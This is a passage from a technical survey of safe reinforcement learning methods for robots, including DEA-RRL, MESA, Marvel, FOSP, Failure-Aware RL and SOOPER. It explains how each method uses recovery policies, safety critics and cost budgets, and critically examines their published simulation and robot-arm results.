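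DEA-RRL stops training the critic and the recovery policy once online learning begins, so the task policy learns in an environment that no longer shifts. This frozen backup can also protect other policies. When Zhang and colleagues attached it to an unconstrained policy on PointGoal1, violations fell from 75% of test episodes to none in 500, while reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. Recovery RL's backup left violations at 12% and cut the reward to 5.5. However, a frozen backup cannot correct its mistakes or adapt to changes in the robot, such as worn brakes.

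DEA-RRL also needed much more data than Recovery RL. Its offline set drew on 2 million transitions, half from random actions and half from ordinary training without safety measures. The violation counts in the table exclude any violations that occurred during this data collection. That does not matter in a simulator, but on a real robot, collecting the data would require the unprotected training that the method is supposed to replace.

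### MESA: adapting the critic to a robot that has changed

Worn brakes, a weak battery or a failed motor can change which actions lead to unsafe states, even though the unsafe states themselves stay the same. In 2021, Luo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Recovery RL, designed MESA to handle such changes. It trains a safety critic on recordings from several environments with different dynamics, then adapts the critic with a small set of recordings from the target environment.

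Simply pooling all the recordings can produce a poor compromise. If one simulated robot stops within 20 centimetres and another needs 50, a critic trained on both learns a blurred boundary that is right for neither. MESA uses *meta-learning* to look for a starting point from which a few updates lead to a good critic for any one robot. For each training environment i, it first takes a trial update of the critic's parameters ψ:

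ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)

Lᵢ is the critic's error on recordings from environment i, and α is the step size. MESA then adjusts ψ to reduce the total error *after* these trial updates, L₁(ψ₁′) + L₂(ψ₂′) + …. In the target environment, it updates the critic on the small new dataset and trains a recovery policy on the same data. Learning then continues as in Recovery RL.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. MESA's gains were clearest on a half-cheetah and an Ant with a disabled joint, where it had up to 50% fewer violations than the methods it was compared with and did the task about as well as the best of them. On two navigation tasks, it was only slightly safer than a critic trained on pooled recordings, probably because the changes in dynamics barely affected which behaviour was safe. On the pole-balancing task, the results were about equal.

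MESA also worked on a kind of damage that was not in its training data. After training only on half-cheetahs with one dead joint, it learned to control one whose joints had 50 to 95% of their normal power. It had fewer violations than the critic with pooled data and performed the task better.

The method's weakness is that it needs a small dataset from the target environment, and this dataset must contain violations. For the navigation tasks, 100 to 200 transitions were enough, with 15 and 36 violations. The half-cheetah dataset contained 40,000 transitions, and the robot's head was touching the ground in 2,400 of them. Recording continued after each violation, so there were fewer than 2,400 separate falls. A quarter of this data worked nearly as well, but an eighth did not.

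Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments as data. These logs could cover the training environments, where other robots have already failed in various ways. They are less likely to exist for the target environment, because a robot whose joint has just failed has no record of falling with that fault. Someone would have to let it fall first, or start with a critic that has not yet adapted to the fault. Luo and colleagues expect such a critic to err on the side of caution, since much of its training data shows violations, and to become less cautious as it learns from the robot's own experience.

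## Marvel and FOSP: fine-tuning a policy that was trained offline

Recovery RL learns its critic and recovery policy from recorded data, but its task policy starts untrained. An agent can also learn the task itself offline, under a cost limit, and then fine-tune the resulting policy online. If the offline training went well, the agent is already competent and safe when online learning starts. Two methods from 2024, Marvel and FOSP, follow this plan, and both had to deal with problems that appear as soon as online learning begins.

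### Why a cautious policy stops improving

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) first tried simply training a policy and its critics offline, then passing them to SAC-Lagrangian, the online algorithm that SaGui also uses. On the simulated task BallCircle, the policy stayed far below the cost limit for a long time but earned little reward. It did worse than a policy that started from random values.

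The critics cause this. The cost critic estimates the expected total cost after an action. The offline algorithm, CPQ, deliberately raises this estimate for actions missing from the data, so that the policy avoids them. For actions in the data, the critic underestimates the cost, because most recorded steps have zero cost and it learns to predict zero for almost everything in the recordings.

Suppose the staircase robot can take a detour, which is in the recordings, or a short route, which is not.

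| Route | Reward | True cost | Offline estimate of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Short route | 20 | 5 | 30 |

SAC-Lagrangian trains the policy to favor the action with the highest reward minus λ times cost. With λ = 1, the true scores are 8 for the detour and 15 for the short route, but the offline estimates give 10 and −10. The robot therefore takes the detour and never collects the experience that would correct the estimate of 30.

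A falling λ may not solve this, because CPQ also distorts the reward estimates. The robot's cost is below the limit, so λ drops, and with accurate reward estimates the short route would score higher again once λ was below 1/3. But CPQ counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is below a threshold. If every action along the short route looks too costly, the estimated reward of that route shrinks towards zero, and the robot prefers the detour whatever the value of λ.

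Chen and colleagues checked the critics by comparing their estimates with the results of simulated runs. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the critic puts all the actions in the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. "After" means after Marvel's first remedy.

| Critic | Starting points | BallCircle, before | BallCircle, after | CarRun, before | CarRun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
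| Reward | From the recordings | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Reward | Random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Cost | From the recordings | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Cost | Random | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Seven of the eight correlations were negative before the remedy, so the critics often ranked actions worse than random guessing would. A rank correlation cannot show whether estimates are too high or too low, so that part of the explanation rests on how CPQ works and how rare costs are in the data.

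### Marvel's first remedy: realigning the critics

Before online learning starts, Marvel trains both critics again on the same recordings, without the offline penalties. The policy π₀ stays frozen, and the critics learn what π₀ would actually earn and cost. Chen and colleagues call this step *value pre-alignment*. The target for the cost critic is:

target = c + γ · E[Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′ | s′)]

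The reward critic has the same target, with r in place of c and its own weight α. The logarithm raises both estimates in states where π₀ spreads its probability over many actions. An action with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1α, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3α. The higher reward estimate encourages the agent to explore those states.

A theorem limits the remaining error after K rounds of this training:

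error ≤ √(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γᴷ · (initial error)

C is the largest ratio of how often π₀ visits a state and action to how often that pair appears in the recordings, and ε reflects limited data and imperfect networks. With γ = 0.99, the first term stays at 100√(Cε) however many rounds are run, while the second falls to 1% of the initial error after about 460 rounds.

The theorem measures the error in the states π₀ visits, but fine-tuning is meant to take the agent to other states. In the table, the correlations for random starting points in CarRun are still close to zero after realignment. Chen and colleagues also found that the estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. They welcome this because it makes the agent explore, but acknowledge that it raises the risk of costly actions.

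### Marvel's second remedy: a feedback controller for the penalty

The multiplier λ restrains the agent now that it explores more. Offline training does not supply a usable starting value for λ. On BallCircle, another offline algorithm, BEAR-Lagrangian, ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online learning needed about 0.65. Starting from zero is also risky, because the ordinary update rule raises λ slowly.

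Marvel sets λ with a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that also keeps ovens at a set temperature. It responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the current trend:

λ = max(0, K_p · e + I + K_d · D)

Here e is the smoothed amount by which episode cost exceeds the limit. I is a running sum of K_i times the excess, never below zero. D is the recent rise in cost, or zero if cost is falling.

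If the limit is 20 and the cost jumps from 20 to 60, then with K_p = K_d = 0.01 and K_i = 0.001, and ignoring the smoothing, λ immediately becomes 0.4 + 0.04 + 0.4 = 0.84. The ordinary rule corresponds to the middle term alone, so it would need 17 rounds at that cost to reach 0.65.

The controller also adjusts its own strength:

new K_p = K_p · (1 + α · (average cost − limit) / average cost)

K_i follows the same kind of rule, and both stay between a tenth of their starting value and ten times it. The rule is meant to produce a strong response when the average cost is far above the limit and a gentle one when it is near the limit. But it can cut K_p much faster than it can raise it. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 20, an average cost of 40 raises K_p by only 5%, while an average cost of 2 cuts it by 90% in a single round. K_p then needs at least 25 rounds to recover, since it can never grow by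 more than 10% per round. The response to a sudden danger after a very safe period would therefore be weak, though K_d partly makes up for this because it never decreases.

### What Marvel achieved

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table shows average reward and average cost per episode for six of them, with a cost limit of 20. "Early" means one fifth of the way through fine-tuning, after 100 updates for the first four tasks and 800 for the last two. The agent completes three episodes before each update.

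| Task | Offline policy | Direct fine-tuning, early | From scratch, early | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 171 / 88.9 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 346 / 22.1 | 1,056 / 75.4 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 49 / 16.4 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 337 / 74.3 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
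| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 39 / 0.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |

Marvel was within the limit at both points on every task in the table, including CarRun and AntCircle, where the offline policies had been over it before fine-tuning. Other methods did better by the end on two tasks. On BallRun, training from scratch earned a slightly higher reward, 315, at about the same cost. On AntCircle, policy expansion (PEX), which keeps the offline policy beside a new one, earned 6.9 and also met the limit.

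The main text says that all the baselines used Marvel's controller, but an appendix says that direct fine-tuning did not. The conclusion holds either way, because when Chen and colleagues used the controller without realigned critics, learning stalled much as it did under direct fine-tuning. With realigned critics and the ordinary rule for λ, cost fell much more slowly. A controller with fixed strength kept the average cost near the limit, but individual readings were often far above it.

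Another test on BallCircle separated the parts of the realignment:

| What Marvel realigns | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics, with the logarithm term | 604 | 19.8 |
| Both critics, without it | 511 | 16.9 |
| Only the reward critic | 365 | 11.2 |
| Only the cost critic | 64 | 5.3 |
| Two new critics instead of the pretrained ones | 1 | 51.0 |

Repairing only the cost critic barely helped on this task, so the distorted reward estimates were probably the larger problem. On another task, CarRun, repairing only the reward critic made the cost rise sharply above the limit.

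### FOSP: learning offline inside a world model

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) is designed for robots that rely on camera images. As in Recovery RL's image tasks, a world model compresses each image and predicts what follows, but here it also predicts the reward and the cost. Offline, the agent learns from the recordings and from 15-step futures generated by the world model.

Imagined futures can make bad actions look good, because the policy may seek out situations where the model is wrong. FOSP therefore learns a separate value V for each state and uses it, in place of the value of the policy's next action, to update the critics. The loss for V is lopsided:

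loss = |κ − 1| · (Q − V)² if Q < V, and κ · (Q − V)² otherwise

With κ = 0.8, V approaches the value of better-than-average actions without searching for the best possible one. The idea comes from implicit Q-learning, which DEA-RRL also uses. As written, FOSP's version is less strict because the imagined futures contain the policy's own actions, some of which are not in the recorded data. A second term in the critic's loss uses the recorded rewards because the model's predictions are poor early in training.

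The policy then imitates the recorded actions, some more strongly than others. The weight of an action is:

w = u · exp(β₁ A_r) + (1 − u) · exp(−β₂ A_c)

Here u is the estimated chance of staying safe from the current state. A_r and A_c measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than is typical in that state. Suppose A_r and A_c are both 0.1 for driving on and −0.1 for reversing, and each β is 10, the published setting.

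| Position of the staircase robot | Weight of driving on | Weight of reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the stairs (u = 0.95) | 2.60 | 0.49 |
| Near the stairs (u = 0.1) | 0.60 | 2.48 |

A single policy thus optimizes reward in the safe region and reduces cost outside it, much as Recovery RL's two policies do together. In the safe region, it is also penalized for predicted cost.

### A new policy beside the old one

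When online learning starts, FOSP freezes the offline policy and adds a new one. Both propose an action, and each proposal gets a score:

score = Q_r / (largest possible reward) − Q_c / (largest possible cost)

The agent picks at random between the frozen policy's action and the new policy's action, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / α). Only the new policy learns, and it no longer has to imitate the recordings. The frozen policy is meant to prevent a sudden drop in performance while the new one is still weak.

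How reliably the agent picks the higher-scoring action depends on α. Suppose the old policy's action scores 0.3 higher. The published formula divides the scores by α, and the paper lists α = 10, so the agent would pick that action only 51% of the time. If the software instead multiplies the scores by 10, as the stable results suggest it may, the figure is 95%.

The score also lets a high reward compensate for a high cost. Recovery RL rejects any action above its risk threshold, while FOSP has no threshold and sometimes carries out the worse proposal. This scheme comes from PEX, which did best of the baselines on AntCircle in Marvel's tests but exceeded the cost limit on BallCircle, CarCircle and CarRun, both early and at the end. FOSP adds a world model and a score that subtracts cost, but no experiment shows which of these matters.

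### FOSP in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to the simulator used to test SaGui. The recordings were 600 runs, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. After 500,000 online steps, FOSP's average reward across the tasks was 16.2 and its average cost per episode was 0.54. SafeDreamer, an earlier safe method with a world model, had a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 1.01 after the same pretraining, and Recovery RL had a reward of 6.9 and a cost of 0.91. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a reward of 20.8 and a cost of about 170.

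The average cost per episode changed as follows during fine-tuning:

| Task | Start | 20,000 steps | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| PointPush1 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Cost fell quickly on most tasks, but on PointGoal1 it more than doubled before it fell.

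A world model trained only on recordings of safe runs predicted zero cost everywhere, so the policy drove straight through hazards. When the model was trained only on unsafe runs, it predicted danger everywhere, and the agent lost the ability to do the task. These results agree with Thananjeyan and colleagues' view that recordings should contain failures, but they also show that recordings need to include safe behaviour.

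FOSP also adapted when Cao and colleagues moved it from PointGoal1 to PointGoal2, which has more hazards and more types of hazard. It performed poorly when the scenery changed, because it no longer recognised the hazards or the goal.

### FOSP on a robot arm

In the physical test, a Franka robot arm had to touch a target without touching obstacles. A person steered it by remote control to record 200 runs, 50 of which included a collision. The arm then faced three new situations, and each fine-tuning phase had 40 rounds. Each percentage comes from 20 trials.

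| What changed | Success before / during / after | Collision before / during / after |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the obstacles | 40% / 45% / 65% | 50% / 40% / 20% |
| Shape of the target | 30% / 35% / 60% | 50% / 45% / 30% |
| Number of obstacles | 20% / 40% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 20% |

Fine-tuning clearly reduced collisions, from 32 of 60 trials to 14 of 60 across the three situations. The rates for individual situations are rough because each had only 20 trials. For example, four collisions in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

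An appendix states that FOSP can learn "with zero constraint violations", but the arm hit something in 40 to 45% of trials during fine-tuning. If each of the 40 rounds followed one trial, that means 16 to 18 collisions per situation. The offline policy had failed in at least half of the trials before fine-tuning, so freezing it preserved a policy that was not safe in the new setting.

### The first online steps

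Neither method limits the cost of the first online episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel's cost may spike when the realigned critics lead the agent into new states, and they rely on the controller to bring it down quickly. The spike can last a while even if the starting policy is safe. On CarRun, with BEAR-Lagrangian as the offline algorithm, the offline policy had an average cost of 17, but after 100 updates of Marvel (300 episodes) the average was 60. It was back within the limit by the end of fine-tuning.

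FOSP tries to avoid the spike by continuing to use the old policy alongside the new one. Its protection is therefore limited by the quality of the old policy and of the critics that choose between the two policies. A fine-tuning method can also add a recovery policy, as Failure-Aware RL does, or fall back on the offline policy under rules that support a proof, as Wendl and colleagues' method does.

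The published numbers give little information about individual accidents in this period. Marvel's costs are averages over episodes and five runs, so like SaGui's they can hide a large total. On BallCircle, 1,500 episodes at an average cost of 19 add up to 28,500 units of cost, all within the limit. Chen and colleagues also plot cumulative cost against the best reward so far, and Marvel reaches a given reward with the least cumulative cost. Their learning curves omit the starting point.

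FOSP's costs in simulation are also averages per episode. Cao and colleagues report "cost regret" as well, which is the total cost recorded during training divided by the number of steps. On the robot arm, they count trials with a collision, so a trial with two collisions counts once.

### How safe the starting policies are now

Marvel's offline policies came from CPQ, a 2022 method, and two of the six in the table were over the limit. Newer methods do better on DSRL, the collection of recorded data that also supplied Marvel's tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOCAL, which estimates which states are dead ends, where no policy can avoid a violation. Training only reduces violations in those states, and it increases reward in the others. When it acts, FOCAL masks unsafe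 actions much as SQRL does.

Across 26 simulated tasks, only FOCAL and an earlier method called FISOR kept their average cost within the limit on every task. CPQ exceeded the limit on 14 tasks, and on the other 12 its reward was no higher than that of the worst recorded episode.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 38 tasks. Its method, QPT, predicts several possible actions from recent history and a target reward and cost, then uses critics to choose among them. QPT was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks. FISOR exceeded the limit on five, none of which were among FOCAL's 26 tasks.

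The two comparisons report different results for the older methods. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CPQ's average cost per episode was about 26 in Keswani and colleagues' table and about 3 in Hu and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues set a looser limit, 10 instead of 5, which should have allowed more cost. Tuning more likely explains the difference, because they evaluated several configurations of each method and reported the best. Choosing a configuration this way on a physical robot would mean trying out unsafe policies.

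In both papers, "safe" means that the average cost over 20 episodes and three training runs is within the limit, so an individual run can still be unsafe. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Since cost cannot be negative, one run must have averaged nearly twice the limit. The tests also use the same simulated environments that produced the recordings, so they do not cover changes like the new obstacles in the Franka arm experiment.

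Neither paper fine-tunes its offline policy, so they do not show whether a better starting policy makes fine-tuning safer. Combining FOCAL with Marvel would require learning a new critic, because FOCAL's safety critic estimates the worst future violation and Marvel needs the expected total cost. In Marvel's test on BallCircle, starting with new critics produced almost no reward and a cost of 51.

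## Failure-Aware RL: offline training and recovery together on real robot arms

Marvel and FOSP begin online learning with a trained policy, but neither has a second policy for getting the robot out of danger. *Failure-Aware RL*, published in January 2026, adds one. Its method, FARL, trains a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model offline. It then fine-tunes the task policy on the robot while keeping the other two fixed.

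FARL targets *intervention-requiring failures*, which the robot cannot undo by itself, such as spilling water, breaking a glass, knocking an object out of reach or damaging its own arm. After such a failure, training stops until a person has reset the scene or repaired the damage. A puck sliding a few centimetres the wrong way does not count, because the robot can push it back. The designer marks each intervention-requiring failure with a cost of 1.

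### One step of fine-tuning

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how the action will change them. It also predicts the cost.
3. The model converts its prediction back into an ordinary observation, from which the task policy chooses its next action. This repeats for H steps.
4. FARL adds up the predicted costs, with later ones counting for less:

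C = ĉ₀ + γĉ₁ + γ²ĉ₂ + … + γᴴĉ_H

5. If C is at most ε, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the recovery policy's action.

In this example, a robot arm is pushing a glass past a wall, with H = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3. These values are invented because the paper does not report its own.

| Proposal | Cost now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | C | Action carried out |
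|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast push | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Recovery |
| Gentle push | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Task |

With H = 2, the fast push would score only 0.06 and pass. A longer horizon gives an earlier warning, but each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. The researchers found that a short horizon was enough. They contrast this with Recovery RL's critic, which covers the whole episode. However, at its published settings, discounting limited that critic's warnings to between two and six steps.

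C can exceed 1, so it is not strictly a probability. For example, if the glass would touch the wall for three steps, all three count.

The prediction uses the latest task policy, so the risk estimate changes as that policy learns, even though the world model is fixed. But the prediction also assumes that the task policy will stay in control for the whole horizon. In the example, the recovery policy might still save the glass one or two steps later. FARL can therefore block more actions than necessary. Zhang and colleagues at Tongji University criticised Recovery RL for the same problem.

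### Recordings of success, rescue and failure

Each part learns from its own kind of recording.

| Part | What the recordings show | Source in simulation, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | The task being done | 20 runs by a moderately skilled agent |
| Recovery policy | Escapes from near-failures | 120 runs by a hand-written program |
| World model | The task runs, plus failures | 20,000 to 200,000 transition sequences containing failures |

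Both policies first learn to imitate their recordings and then improve offline with the algorithm from *Uni-O4* (Lei et al., 2024). The researchers produced the simulated failures by running the pretrained policy with added noise, so the failures resemble those that fine-tuning is likely to cause.

An operator records all three kinds of data on the physical arm by remote control. To record rescues, the operator waits until the robot is approaching a failure and then corrects it. To record failures, the operator steers the robot into states it would probably reach by itself. Each kind takes 10 to 20 minutes per task, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes.

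The paper reports 40 to 80 recordings, apparently of each kind, but does not count the failures in them. If each failure recording contains one failure, the operator staged 40 to 80 failures to protect a training session of 50 episodes. Without protection, the robot could have failed in at most 50 episodes. For a single session, the preparation may cause more failures than it prevents. As with Recovery RL, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the staged failures do. They did little in these experiments because the "fragile" object was only assumed to be fragile.

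### Learning from a mixture of actions

FARL fine-tunes the task policy with PPO, which raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the policy's average in that state. The difference is the *advantage*, A. For each recorded step, PPO maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − k, 1 + k) · A), where ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The clip removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fraction k in one round.

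FARL trains on the actions that the robot carried out, including those of the recovery policy, so its task policy can learn the rescue. Recovery RL instead records the action that the task policy proposed, which does little to teach that policy the rescue. Suppose that near the wall FARL's task policy pulls back with probability 0.1, and that pulling back has a positive advantage. With k = 0.2, one round can raise the probability to about 0.12, and later rounds can raise it further.

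If pulling back delays the task and the reward includes no penalty for breaking the glass, pulling back may have a negative advantage. PPO then makes this safe action less likely.

PPO also assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions. In the example, if FARL replaces every push, the robot pulls back on every visit to that state, although the task policy would pull back on only one visit in ten. SaGui reduces this mismatch with importance weights, and Daneshmand and colleagues exclude recovery steps from the policy update. FARL's published objective includes neither correction.

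A theorem in the paper states that recovery improves the reward by at least:

p · δ · (1 − e) − (a term proportional to e)

Here p is the average chance that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ is how much better the safe actions are than the risky ones, and e is the recovery policy's failure rate. With p = 0.1, δ = 2 and e = 0.05, the first term is 0.19. The theorem adds little to its assumption that safe actions earn more. It compares the actions carried out with and without recovery, so it does not show that PPO ends up with a better policy, and it sets no limit on failures.

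The first version of *Failure-Aware RL* also left a gap, because it assumed only that safe actions are better on average, and a recovery policy might choose unusually poor ones. A later version assumes instead that the safe actions the recovery policy itself chooses are better on average.

### FailureBench: four simulated tasks

The researchers built FailureBench by adding failures to tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of fine-tuning. The last two columns come from ablations that each replace one part of FARL.

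| Task | Failure | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a target | Puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal | Ball leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object behind a wall | Object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | Robot or object hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

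Compared with Uni-O4, which fine-tunes without recovery, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average and up to 65.8% fewer on a single task. Its reward was similar or higher. But on the task with the wall, it still had 3,393 failed episodes in a million steps, or about one every 295 steps. At the physical robot's speed of five steps per second, that would be about one failure per minute.

Three standard safe algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and P3O) earned far less reward than FARL when they fine-tuned the same pretrained policy. On the task with the puck, FARL scored 4,594 and the best of the three scored 421. The researchers suspect that these algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned offline. Chen and colleagues traced a similar problem to miscalibrated offline estimates. The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show whether the three algorithms failed more or less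 often than FARL.

Both ablations increased failures on every task. The increases were largest with the rolling ball, where Recovery RL's critic led to 92% more failures and the planner to 130% more. On the wall task, the increases were smaller, at 25% and 11%, but also clear because the results varied little between runs. On the vase task, FARL's results had a standard deviation of 711 episodes, more than twice the difference between the methods.

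The first ablation suggests that predicting the next few steps works better than estimating risk directly. But the world model also differs from the critic in other ways, since it learns to predict rewards and future states as well as cost, while the critic is a simple network that estimates only risk. The second ablation keeps the world model but replaces the recovery policy with a planner that looks for the highest reward among plans predicted to be safe. The planner therefore pursues the task during recovery, whereas the recovery policy learned only to escape, and this difference in goals may explain part of the result.

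### Three tasks on a physical arm

In the physical tests, a Franka arm performed three tasks. It pushed an object around a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf, where the ball rolled unpredictably even when pushed straight. A camera tracked the positions of the objects. Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. According to the *Failure-Aware RL* project page, both methods started from the same policy with the same amount of exploration noise.

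FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. The paper counts failing state-action pairs, so an accident lasting several steps may count several times. Suppose the baseline has ten accidents of four steps each and FARL has five of two steps each. The failure count would fall by 75%, but human interventions would fall by only 50%.

The reported 11.3% performance gain also needs careful interpretation because it is measured against FARL's own starting score. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

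| Task | Method | Reward before | Reward after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Uni-O4 | 343 | 369 | +7.5% |
| Wall | FARL | 350 | 364 | +3.9% |
| Moving flower | Uni-O4 | 263 | 308 | +17.4% |
| Moving flower | FARL | 321 | 385 | +19.6% |
| Soccer | Uni-O4 | 513 | 616 | +20.1% |
| Soccer | FARL | 579 | 639 | +10.4% |

By the same measure, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0% on average. FARL finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the third. The starting scores differ even though the policies were the same, and their standard deviations are above 120, so the final gaps of 23 and 76 points are weak evidence. A safer conclusion is that FARL reduced failures without an obvious loss of reward, although this too rests on three tasks, with a single failure total for each method and task.

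In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of FARL on five other tasks with a different robot arm. They added it to a system in which a person watches the training and takes over when necessary. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 24.6%. The success rate of the final policies also fell, from 81% to 77%, but with 20 test episodes per task, this difference is only four episodes in 100 and could be due to chance.

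This version replaced the world model with an image classifier, so it does not test FARL's main component. The classifier was unreliable on tasks where a failure barely changes the image. On two such tasks, inserting a memory module and wiping a whiteboard, the final policies succeeded in 75% and 80% of trials, compared with 85% on both without FARL. Deng and colleagues also argue that most human effort goes into helping robots that are stuck but not in danger, a situation FARL does not detect. Their method, which intervenes when progress stalls, reduced human control to 14.6% and raised success to 88%.

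### When the recovery action does harm

FARL checks only the action that the task policy proposes. If that action fails the check, the robot carries out the recovery action without checking it, even if pulling away from a wall would knock over a vase behind the arm.

The theorem allows for this with its failure rate e, but even a small rate adds up over a rescue. If each recovery action has a 5% chance of being unsafe and a rescue takes ten steps, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 40%, assuming the steps are independent. False alarms add to the risk because they can activate the recovery policy in states unlike the near-failures it learned from, where its behaviour is hard to predict. In Daneshmand and colleagues' tests, a four-legged robot fell more often with an unreliable recovery policy than with no recovery policy.

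*Failure-Aware RL* does not report which policy was in control when each failure happened, so the remaining failures could have happened because the world model didn't predict them or because the recovery policy didn't prevent them. The world model could also predict the result of the recovery action, and the robot could stop and call a person if neither the task policy's action nor the recovery action looked safe. This would require a second prediction at each step, and stopping would have to be safe.

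### Failures that the recordings do not contain

A second prediction would not help with a failure that is absent from the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models often predict familiar outcomes for unfamiliar situations. It therefore treats a situation as unsafe when an ensemble's predictions disagree, a signal CARL also uses. FARL's switching rule contains no measure of uncertainty.

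Ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal prediction errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained an ensemble of models on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models kept agreeing on the wrong prediction until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead measure the gap between the model's prediction and what the robot then observes. Their safety filter considers every state within a certain distance of the next prediction and chooses its action based on the least safe one. This distance grows when recent predictions have been poor.

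Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using recorded movements that would miss without it. When the model received its observations ten steps late, the filter prevented about twice as many misses as the best alternative. FARL could use the same signal, since it has a prediction and a new observation at every step. But the signal appears only after the model has been wrong, which is too late if that first error leads to a broken glass. For this reason, Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee.

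The recovery policy could also learn from new failures. FARL keeps it fixed because failure data are scarce, and the researchers found that this made exploration safer. In *Recova* (2026), a person demonstrates a solution whenever the robot has no suitable recovery, and the demonstration is added to the training data. On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% to 0% over four rounds of data collection. This approach suits failures that can be repaired, such as a dropped part, but not those like a broken glass, where a demonstration after the failure comes too late.

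## SOOPER: falling back on a cautious prior policy, with a proof

FARL checks the task policy's proposal but not the recovery action that replaces it. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026, falls back on a *prior policy*, which must already keep the robot within its cost budget but may do the task slowly. A second policy, the learner, may act only while the prior could still take over and finish the episode within the budget.

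### Checking the budget before each action

At step t the learner proposes an action, and SOOPER computes a total:

total = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The terms before Q add up to the cost the robot has already incurred in this episode. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior.

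The table applies this rule, without discounting, to the staircase robot with a budget of 10. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends on the marked strip of floor beside the stairs.

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Allowance for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Learner |
| 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Learner |
| 30 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | Learner |
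| 31 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 | Prior |

At step 31 the learner proposes to stay on the strip, and the total reaches 11. The prior can still finish within the budget because the check at step 30 allowed 5 for that step's action and everything the prior would do afterwards. The action used 1, so the prior's expected cost is at most 4 and the total is at most 9.

SQRL and Recovery RL compare every action with the same risk threshold, whatever happened earlier in the episode. SOOPER's rule becomes stricter as the robot uses up its budget, so a robot with enough budget left can enter places that the prior would avoid.

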